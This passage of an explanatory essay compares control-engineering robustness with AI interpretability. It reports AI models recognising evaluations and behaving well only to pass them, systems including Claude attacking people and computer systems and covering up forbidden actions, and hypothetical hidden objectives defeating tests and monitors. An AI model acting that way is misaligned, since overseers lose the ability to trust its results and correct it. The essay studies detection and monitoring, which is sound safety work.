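For the cruise controller, T is largest at 0.35 radians per second, where it is 1.14, so the relative error at that frequency must stay below 1/1.14, or about 0.87. At 5 radians per second T is only 0.195, so the plant's true response may differ from the design model's by up to 5.1 times the size of the model's response. Åström and Murray conclude that the transmission's fast behaviour is unimportant for this design. They add that plants with many resonances are an exception, because their response can be large again at high frequencies.

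The test also gives the right warning about A and C. Under unit feedback the product of δ and T peaks at 1.03, so stability is not guaranteed. With the gain cut to 0.2 it peaks at 0.58, which guarantees stability for C and for any other plant whose error is no larger. But a loop that fails the test may still be stable. B fails badly, with a product of 1.98 for constant inputs, even though feedback controls B very well.

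### Optimal and adaptive controllers

By the 1970s engineers could calculate the best possible controller for a given design model. The standard method, known as LQG, combines a linear quadratic regulator, which requires the plant's whole state, with a Kalman filter, which estimates that state from noisy measurements. A regulator that measures the state directly is guaranteed to keep the loop stable even if the plant's gain is only half of what the engineer assumed. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that there is no guaranteed margin for such errors once the filter is in the loop.

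The proof is a counterexample with just two state variables. Two numbers shape the controller: q, which sets how heavily it penalises deviations compared with control effort, and σ, the intensity of the disturbances it expects. If the plant's true gain is m times the assumed one, stability requires, among other things, that

m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

When q and σ are close to zero, d and f are both close to 4, and the loop can tolerate a gain at most 6.25% higher than assumed. When q and σ are both 10,000, a gain 0.01% too high makes it unstable. Each of these controllers is optimal for its design model.

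This doesn't make every LQG controller fragile. Doyle suggested that engineers could recover some robustness by designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, which makes it less than optimal. But they have to check each design's margin, because optimality is no evidence of one. Gevers, in *Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, likewise warns that in optimal control generally, the best controller for one system can destabilise another very close to it.

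Adaptive control might seem to be the answer, since an adaptive controller keeps adjusting itself to the plant it actually has. By 1980 theorists had proved several such algorithms stable, on the assumption that the designer knew certain facts about the plant's structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could happen when that assumption failed. Their simulated plant was

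2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The design model contained only the first factor. The second represents fast, well-damped behaviour and has no effect on a constant input. The controller adjusted two gains, one applied to the target and one, k, to the measured output. In the design model, k can safely be arbitrarily large. On the full plant, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17, or 26 times its starting value of 0.65.

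Rohrs and colleagues held the target constant and added a small sinusoidal disturbance to the output. The output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but k kept drifting, and after several hundred seconds the loop went unstable. With a constant target, they found no disturbance frequency that the controller withstood. Making the disturbance smaller only postponed the failure, which took about four times as long at half the amplitude.

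Karl Åström explained the drift in a comment printed with the paper. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. On this plant, for any value of k, a gain of k on the output and k + 0.5 on the target bring the output exactly to the target. The data therefore fit k = 0.65 and k = 20 equally well, and a slight disturbance can push the controller from one towards the other.

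Åström argued that a target that varied slowly, and by enough, would prevent this. He also noted that several practical systems monitor how informative their data are, and add test signals or switch off adaptation when necessary. He summed up the principle as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues were less confident. They accepted that richer signals could help, but called for "safety nets" such as a backup controller already known to be stable. Decades of work followed, but *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, reports that practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems long remained an open problem. Its own solution applies only to a class of linear plants whose full state is accessible.

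### Does a controller have to contain a model?

Some theorists have argued, usually citing two results that are narrower than they sound, that successful control always requires a model of the thing controlled. If they are right, there is a limit to how much a controller can leave out.

Integral action is a simple case of the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. The heated plate from earlier stayed 0.8 degrees off target because its controller needed some error to respond to. A controller with integral action instead adds up the error over time and sets the heater according to the running total. If the temperature settles at all, the error must be zero, since otherwise the total would still be changing. This argument doesn't depend on any number in the design model, and Åström applies it to nonlinear plants as well as linear ones in the lecture slides *Feedback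 Fundamentals* (2020).

An integrator is a very small model of a constant disturbance, because it holds its output steady when it has no input. Its gain of 1/s is infinite at s = 0, so the loop's sensitivity is zero there. To cancel a steady vibration of frequency ω completely, the controller needs a term with s² + ω² in its denominator. That term is infinite at the vibration's frequency and can generate the vibration with no input. Under the internal model principle, a controller must contain a model of this kind if it has to cancel a disturbance exactly and keep doing so when the plant changes slightly.

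People often shorten the internal model principle to the claim that a regulator must contain a model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on LessWrong, says of this version that "every word needs a footnote". The controller needs a model only of the kind of disturbance it must remove. To cancel a helicopter's 17 Hz vibration, it needs something that generates a 17 Hz signal, but not a full model of the airframe.

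The good regulator theorem is worded more broadly. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to each state of a system with an action. The state and the action together determine an outcome. They define the best regulator as one that minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero if the outcome is always the same.

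Their proof starts with a regulator that already minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Suppose it sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. It could then make the outcomes more predictable by favoring the action whose outcome is already more common overall. That is impossible if the entropy is already at its minimum, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore always use the same action in that state without increasing the entropy. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

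That is a weak sense of "model". If running the heater at full power produced the same temperature in all weather, a regulator that always ran it at full power would be optimal, and its "model" would hold no information about the weather. The definition of success is also odd, because a room that is always at 5°C has zero entropy and so counts as perfectly regulated. The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator either, as Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models and say only that these are unnecessarily complex.

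*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and notes a continuing debate over whether the paper proves what its title claims. Some still accept that claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, grants that regulation requires an internal model and counts a thermostat as having one.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree with earlier critics, including the mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth, that the original theorem falls short, and they prove a replacement. If a device can keep conditions within acceptable limits, such as a room's temperature between 19 and 25°C, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates from its sensors. But the interpretation depends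 on the observer's choices, and the resulting model may be trivial. Neither version of the theorem supports the claim that safe control of an AI model requires a full account of how it works.

### Four conditions for relying on a partial design model

Control engineers have no standard checklist for deciding when a partial design model is good enough, so the four conditions below are a synthesis of the work described so far.

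1. The goal can be stated and measured. At the start of a project, as Gevers points out, the performance objective is typically the one thing the engineer does know. The measurement also has to capture what matters. In Rohrs's simulations the output looked settled while the gain was drifting towards instability, so someone watching only the output would have had no warning.

2. Tests resemble use. A and C gave nearly identical results in an open-loop test and very different ones under feedback. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, explains why this problem is so common: a new controller deliberately changes how the plant behaves, so engineers collect data in one operating environment and use them in another. He concludes that only implementation and measurement can validate a claim about performance. With an AI model, evaluation awareness adds a further difficulty.

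3. The plant does not change faster than engineers can re-measure it. Bitmead opens with a remark of Åström's: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given." Conant and Ashby likewise note that a system whose statistics change over time needs a regulator whose model changes with it. Changes within a known range may need no new measurements, as with the car's mass and gears. Larger ones do, and further training can change an AI model in ways that nobody has listed in advance. Continuous adaptation is a risky substitute for measuring again, since an adaptive controller can learn the wrong thing from uninformative data.

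4. The remaining error can be bounded. The small-gain test allows large errors, but the engineer has to know how large they could be, and the design model has no information about what it omits. Gevers therefore sees good reason to separate two tasks. One experiment fits a simple design model for the controller. Another, which can use a much fuller model, establishes the uncertainty set. The controller can then be simple, but the evidence that it is safe comes from studying the plant in more detail than the controller itself requires.

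## Stating the safety goal and what it demands

The first of the four conditions, a goal that engineers can state and measure, is easy to meet for a heated plate: hold it at 150°F. "Behaving safely" is much vaguer. Developers use phrases like it for at least four different goals:

1. Reduce a known bad behaviour on average.
2. Catch the behaviour when it occurs.
3. Rule out a hidden objective.
4. Guarantee that no input leads to a catastrophe.

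Each goal generally takes more understanding than the one before it. The largest increase comes with the hidden objective, because the earlier goals concern behaviour that someone has already named.

### Known behaviours

Suppose the bad behaviour is revealing private information. Let B(x) be 1 if the AI model does this on input x, and 0 if it doesn't. The first goal is then

average of B(x) over ordinary use ≤ ε,

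where ε is the rate the developer is willing to accept. Checking this takes no knowledge of the network's internals. If a developer picks n inputs at random from ordinary use and sees no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean tests support a claim of one in a thousand.

Training can lower the rate, and AI can now do much of this work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained AI models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, including privacy violation. It took one category at a time, searching the literature and proposing methods and data. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. This was possible because someone had already thought of each failure and written a benchmark with examples of it.

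Even this modest goal depends on realistic tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so the steering could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal, though Nanda and colleagues think this unlikely in this case.

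Catching the behaviour when it occurs is harder than reducing it on average, because the developer has to be right about individual cases. If one action in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that flags 95% of bad actions and 1% of harmless ones raises about 105 false alarms for every bad action it catches. To do better, the developer needs a signal that is present when the AI model misbehaves and absent when it does something that looks similar. Internal features can help, since a lie and an honest mistake may read exactly the same. But a monitor can also pick up the wrong signal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

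### Objectives and inputs that nobody has listed

A hidden objective is an aim that an AI model conceals for as long as revealing it would put the model at a disadvantage. The developer can't collect examples of every possible objective, and the usual evidence from tests may be very weak.

For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would pass each test 99% of the time, while a model without one would always pass. If the tests are independent, 300 straight passes lower the developer's estimate to about 0.26%. But if a model with a hidden objective would recognise every test and behave well on purpose, it would also pass all 300. The estimate would then stay at 5%, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

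Good test results could even be evidence of a hidden objective. The post *Returning to ARC* (the Alignment Research Center) points out that an AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in evaluations. If, in the example, an AI model without a hidden objective fails 2% of tests through ordinary mistakes and one with a hidden objective never fails, fifty flawless results would raise the developer's estimate of the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to about 13%. If a model drifted towards such an objective during training, its scores would also improve, and further training would reinforce the change.

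To rule out a hidden objective, a developer needs evidence that none exists, and that evidence probably has to come from inside the network. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues describe, researchers trained a hidden objective into an AI model, and other researchers who didn't know what it was tried to find it. A successful search shows that the tools can find that kind of objective, but it doesn't show that developers can trust a search that finds nothing. The searchers also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, which might not be available in a real case.

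The fourth goal covers honest mistakes as well as hidden aims, and it has to hold for every x, however rare. Suppose that one input in a billion leads to a catastrophe. A developer who runs a million tests has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service that answers a billion requests a day would average one catastrophe a day. The developer can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs of just 100 tokens. Rarity also offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the harmful inputs.

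Developers can sometimes meet a narrow version of this goal by placing limits outside the network. For instance, an AI model with no connection to a hospital's infusion pumps cannot set a fatal dose, whatever it computes. But this works only for catastrophes someone has foreseen, and each restriction makes the AI model less useful.

### The case for partial understanding

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about how much understanding to aim for. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, one participant recommended either doing something immediately useful or testing whether the field's most ambitious hopes were realistic, and advised against scaling up mediocre results to bigger AI models. Two of the best-known teams have since turned towards immediately useful work.

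In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding aim. The team now chooses a safety problem and measures its progress on a "proxy task", a related problem that it can study in today's AI models.

They mainly argue that partial understanding has already been enough to do useful things. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers who used it had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had spent years on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

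Full understanding still seems far off to Nanda and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant part of the activations unexplained, and larger ones keep revealing concepts that smaller ones missed. Self-repair, in which a network's backup routes take over from a disabled part, makes it hard to tell what that part was doing. AI models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more computation to explain than for a single next token.

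In a footnote, they suggest that a network has some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics that also affect performance. Successes so far have come from the legible part. They are content with strategies that "ignore/bound the messy heuristics", even if this leaves their understanding incomplete.

This is close to identification for control, with the legible structure as the design model. But ignoring the rest of the AI model does not bound it. The helicopter designers could leave out a resonance because they knew roughly where it was, and nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI model's heuristics.

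The team's work on sparse autoencoders also led it to a conclusion control engineers had already reached, that overall fit is a poor guide. For much of 2024, the team judged autoencoders largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, but it later realised it couldn't say what a lower but non-zero error was good for. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

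Judging research by how well it performs on tasks has its own risks. The critical post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability then has to compete with methods that take fewer resources and don't look inside the network. Work then survives by beating those methods on the chosen metric, even though it may not be the work that produces understanding. The post argues that natural language autoencoders, tools that describe activations in words, fail because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description and because the tool may invent thoughts that the AI model never had.

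### Whether neural networks are too complex to explain

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further than the DeepMind team and argue that the field's basic assumption is mistaken. They see neural networks as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. An AI model's weights can take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, which is a billion times less. If such a short explanation were complete, they say, the AI model itself could probably be much smaller. (This counts mainly against explanations that one person can hold at once. Nobody understands an airliner in that way either.)

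They also argue that any short explanation will leave out edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem, but it also applies to their own proposal, representation engineering. This method looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. A pattern for honesty is also a short description of a very large network, and may miss the same edge cases. The method is well suited to reducing or detecting a behaviour that has a name, but it is less clear how it would rule out behaviours nobody has named.

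Much of their case rests on earlier findings in the field that did not hold up well. Saliency maps are images that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

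Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, disputes similar claims. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used an interpretability method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The later discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a transformer continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for other kinds of network. These examples show that interpretability has been useful for performance rather than safety. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, done a few months after Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, is a better counterexample to their conclusion about safety, though steering along a direction is the type of method they recommend.

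### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the most prominent group working towards full understanding. On December 3, 2026, it announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour, but now puts more weight on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

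AI models have become harder to monitor from their outputs and written reasoning alone. There is also more to investigate, because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

These reasons are mostly about urgency. They explain why a developer with incidents to investigate would want usable tools now, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible or that partial understanding can rule out a hidden objective. Investigating bad behaviour with a transcript of it in hand is also easier than showing that no such behaviour will ever occur.

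### The case for full understanding

A few days after the DeepMind team's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of understanding networks completely. Gao (2025) gives two main reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and describes them as a personal view, not necessarily that of OpenAI's team.

The first is that knowing a model's mechanism can settle questions that observing its behaviour cannot. Gao compares this to fixing software. A programmer can print a few values while the program runs, but each run gives little information and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program directly, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, the developer of the AI model that passes all 300 tests cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has a hidden objective, but might be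 able to tell from an account of how it chose its answers.

The other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can predict when it will stop working. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough. A developer who understood why a method worked would have a better idea of which changes could break it.

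Control engineering offers some support for this. An engineer can calculate the effect of a thicker plate using a design model derived from physics, but has to measure again if the model is only a curve fitted to measurements. It isn't clear that today's interpretability research produces knowledge that still applies when the system changes. Nanda and colleagues say that it is hard to predict what will carry over to new types of AI, and that much of the field's current work doesn't transfer well. They also expect the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current ones, at least if they arrive soon.

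One commenter under Gao's post argued that many pragmatic methods involve finding a signal of bad behaviour and then optimising against it. An AI model trained until the signal disappears may have learned to hide the behaviour better. With a fuller understanding, developers might be able to correct the cause instead. The commenter also thought full understanding might be more robust to this kind of concealment, although nobody has yet tested that on an AI model that is trying to hide something.

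### Answering one question about a network

Another commenter questioned whether Gao's goal was coherent. The commenter argued that if it means a human can answer any question about an AI model, it is unattainable, because AI models absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold. A more modest goal is for a human to be able to answer any one question, given plenty of time. But to trust even one answer, the human has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again seems to require knowing all of the detail.

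Gao's supporters could weaken their goal further and accept good heuristic arguments instead of proof. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads (attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the network favours) make it hard in practice. The commenter also sees little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to be somewhat more reliable.

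The first half of the argument about hidden structure is right: a trustworthy answer does depend on the whole network. But it doesn't follow that someone has to understand the whole network. Suppose an AI model refuses a request whenever a score s is above zero, and that

s = known part + everything else.

If the known part is 3 and the rest can never go below −2, the total is at least 1 and the AI model will refuse. This requires knowing only how large the effect of the rest can be, not what the rest does. Engineers use the small-gain test in the same way to show that a feedback loop is stable without explaining the behaviour they left out.

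A useful bound is hard to find in practice. If each layer of an 80-layer network can enlarge a disturbance by up to 10%, a disturbance at the first layer could grow by a factor of 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. An effect of 0.01 could become 20, far more than the known part of the score. Such growth may never happen in practice, but a guarantee has to allow for it unless someone can show that it doesn't.

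Researchers could instead measure the effect of the rest by disabling parts of it, but self-repair makes this unreliable. If either of two parts can produce a behaviour, disabling only one has no effect, and the behaviour disappears only when both are disabled. A network with 1,000 parts has nearly 500,000 pairs to test and about 166 million groups of three.

The commenter's objection matters much more for some goals than for others. A developer who only wants to reduce a bad behaviour on average can sample the AI model's outputs, and any hidden structure that affects the behaviour often enough will show up in the results. A developer concerned about a hidden objective or a rare catastrophe is worried about the hidden structure itself. Some researchers hope to estimate the effects of hidden structure from a network's structure without explaining every part, an approach called mechanistic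 estimation.

There may also be a middle course. A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but no single explanation for all of it. Control engineers already take this approach with aircraft, using different controller settings for different speeds and altitudes. Local explanations could be enough for safety if together they covered every relevant input and the developer could tell which one applied. Speed and altitude are easy to measure, but no one knows which measurements would divide up the inputs to an AI model.

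### How far full understanding has come

In 2022 researchers published an attempt to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model had to continue with "Mary". The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. The explanation left out the feed-forward blocks.

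Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have since found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that contain only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. A person can often understand one fully in a day. The main difference is that the team trained new models instead of starting with an existing one, and set most of their connections to zero so that each part could interact with only a few others.

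These sparse circuits also passed a slightly harder test. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the activations outside it with neutral values, in this case averages. If the averages come from sentences like the one about Mary and John, they still contain some information about the task, for example that the next word should be a name. Gao's team removed most of this information by using averages from the whole range of the network's training text.

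But understanding a few clean circuits is far from understanding a whole network. Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from these networks are generally much less interpretable than the ones in the circuits. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that interpretability researchers have devised, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests. Gao's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, an OpenAI model from 2018. The sparse method can't scale to the largest AI models by itself, but Gao hopes it will reveal patterns that more efficient methods can use, and thinks it could perhaps be extended to explain small parts of existing networks.

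Results from 2026 are mixed. In January, a post introduced AlgZoo, a collection of networks that nobody had yet interpreted, even though each has fewer than 1,500 parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises more encouraging findings from the company Goodfire, which reported that neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire studied mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single identifiable role, and automatically written explanations could predict when they would fire.

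If so few activations account for most of a model's behaviour, that helps anyone trying to reduce a behaviour on average, but it is less reassuring about rare cases. An average increase of 2.9% could be spread evenly across inputs or come from a large change on a very small number of them. testingthewaters praises the research but argues that the difficulty of interpretation depends on the dataset, and recalls that one of the field's original aims was to explain problems that arise in unexpected situations. It is also unknown whether the results apply to the leading developers' models, whose designs are not public.

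### Whether any method can give a guarantee

A common objection to the pragmatic programme is that it can never provide a guarantee. With full understanding, researchers might one day be able to show that an AI model is honestly reporting its beliefs. Probes and steering vectors may make bad behaviour less common, but it is hard to see how they could ever show that the model's reports are honest.

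In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post from May 2025, Nanda wrote that he did not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking or monitoring superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method. He recommended treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss only 1% if their failures were unrelated. The benefit could be much smaller if an AI model is hiding its aims, because the same deception might defeat both monitors.

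This is a reasonable defence of using partial methods to reduce risk. But it leaves the third and fourth goals unmet, so a developer who accepts it has to either settle for a claim about probabilities or restrict what the AI model can do.

In the position paper *Out of Control* (2025), Elija Perrier argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, because current safety methods often fall short of the generality that engineers require of control systems for other technologies. Perrier proposes dividing the problem into layers, from the physical hardware up to the organisations and people around an AI system. For each layer, researchers would set out what they can measure and control, then work out how the controls at different layers affect one another.

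Writing the problem down this way would at least force developers to say which goal they mean. But control theory's guarantees apply only to systems inside a stated uncertainty set, and developers cannot derive that set from the mathematics alone. The helicopter designers got theirs from measurements and long experience with airframes. AI developers can begin to gather similar evidence for a named behaviour, but for a hidden objective they would first need a way to describe the range of objectives that training might have produced.

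## Finding the internal features that matter for safety

If a behaviour already has a name, developers can start looking for its internal features by collecting examples. Suppose they want to know whether an AI model takes its situation for a test. Building a probe for this takes four steps:

1. Choose contrasting examples, some with the property and some without it. Anthropic's researchers have used a prompt about an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, paired with one about an AI simply having a conversation.
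2. Record the AI model's activations on every example, at one layer and at a fixed point in the text.
3. Fit the probe. A simple method is to find a direction from the difference between the two groups' averages, as for steering, and then pick a threshold that separates the groups.
4. Try the probe on situations unlike the ones that went into it.

The choice of examples largely determines what the probe measures. Suppose there are two activations. The first is 2 when the AI model represents its situation as a test and 0 otherwise, and the second rises from 0 to 3 with the formality of the prompt. If the test examples are all fairly formal, with a second activation of 2, and the ordinary ones are all casual, with a second activation of 0, the averages are (2, 2) and (0, 0). The direction between them gives both activations equal weight, so the probe adds them. Every test example scores 4 and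 every ordinary one scores 0, and a threshold of 2.5 separates them perfectly.

Then a lawyer pastes in a contract. The activations are (0, 3), which gives a score of 3, so the probe wrongly classifies the conversation as a test. A casually worded test has activations of (2, 0), which gives a score of 2, so the probe misses it. If the developers had chosen ordinary examples as formal as the tests, the average activations would have been (2, 2) for the tests and (0, 2) for the ordinary examples, and the probe would have used only the first activation.

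Setting aside some of the original examples for the final check would not have revealed the problem, because all the original examples have the same flaw. The check needs formal documents from real users and casually worded tests.

### What an alarm is worth

A probe can pass this check and still raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. If a probe, like the monitor described earlier, catches 95% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one use in 10,000 is bad, then in a million uses it will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. That means 0.94% of its alarms will be correct.

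For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 32,000 harmless examples without a single alarm.

The developer also can't tell from the alarms whether the behaviour happens at all. The probe flags 1.009% of uses, and it would flag 1% if there were no bad cases. To tell these apart, the developer would have to know the false alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

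The same probe is much more useful where bad cases are common. If an investigator applies it to suspicious transcripts and one in ten is bad, 91% of its alarms will be correct. A second, more expensive check on everything the probe flags can also help. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain from the original million. But if the probe misclassifies a contract, the second check might well do the same.

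### Reading activations without labels

Barez and colleagues describe a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to find many properties in activations, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. Researchers had to think of each property before they could probe for it. With three newer tools, they start from the activations and name what they find afterward.

The sparse autoencoder, the oldest of the three, learns a dictionary of directions. Researchers can list the directions most active on a worrying transcript, including ones they would never have thought to look for. But someone still has to work out what each direction means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps.

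For a property that developers can label, the dictionary may also work less well than an ordinary probe. In 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around an AI model's refusals) of kinds that were absent from the training data. Ordinary probes did almost perfectly, even on these unfamiliar jailbreaks, but probes limited to a small number of autoencoder features did distinctly worse on them. One likely reason is that an ordinary probe can use everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

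The second tool, the Jacobian lens, gives its readings as words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the research behind it with a comparison to the brain, where a person can report an image that comes to mind but not the processing that adjusts their posture. The lens improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and scores words from them. The scores can be wrong because the layers in between may rearrange the activations.

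A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens uses an average of many such tables to estimate what the remaining layers would do to the activations before scoring the words. Suppose the first number at the last layer gives the score for the word "yes" and the second gives the score for "test". The logit lens reads a middle-layer vector of (2, 0) as "yes". But if the later layers move the first number to the second position, the Jacobian turns the vector into (0, 2), which reads as "test".

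The averaging can hide effects. If the later layers add a number in half of all contexts and subtract it in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text also contribute a lot of noise. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It showed the intermediate steps of an AI model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

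The lens may also miss some kinds of processing altogether. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment in which an AI model seems to use the fact that a text is in Spanish through two routes. One handles the language automatically, and the other makes the fact available for reporting and reasoning. Interfering with the representation that the lens reads disrupts only the second route. The lens might therefore never detect an unsafe habit that relied on the automatic route.

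Outside tests of the lens have had mixed results. The post *J-Lens* compared it with the older logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smaller version and 22 of the 23 layers of the larger one. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this may not apply to today's AI models. Another post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, found that monitoring with the lens adds almost no overhead while an AI model is writing if the list of words to watch for is short. But someone then has to choose the words, so this kind of monitoring has the same main limitation as a probe.

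### Descriptions in plain language

A natural language autoencoder gives whole sentences. It consists of two further copies of the AI model. One receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match, and researchers measure the match as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

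A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true. To get readable text, the researchers first had Claude guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of various passages, then trained the describing copy on those guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced the guesses with entirely implausible statements in an experiment on a small open AI model, Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as before, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean.

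Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims are often false. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the text never mentioned. They found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. These checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, and there is no similar way to check a claim about what the AI model was thinking.

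The best evidence for the method comes from cases where it led to findings that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Once, a user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. This made them suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

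The method takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation vector it describes. It may also miss information that the AI model cannot express in text, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has planted.

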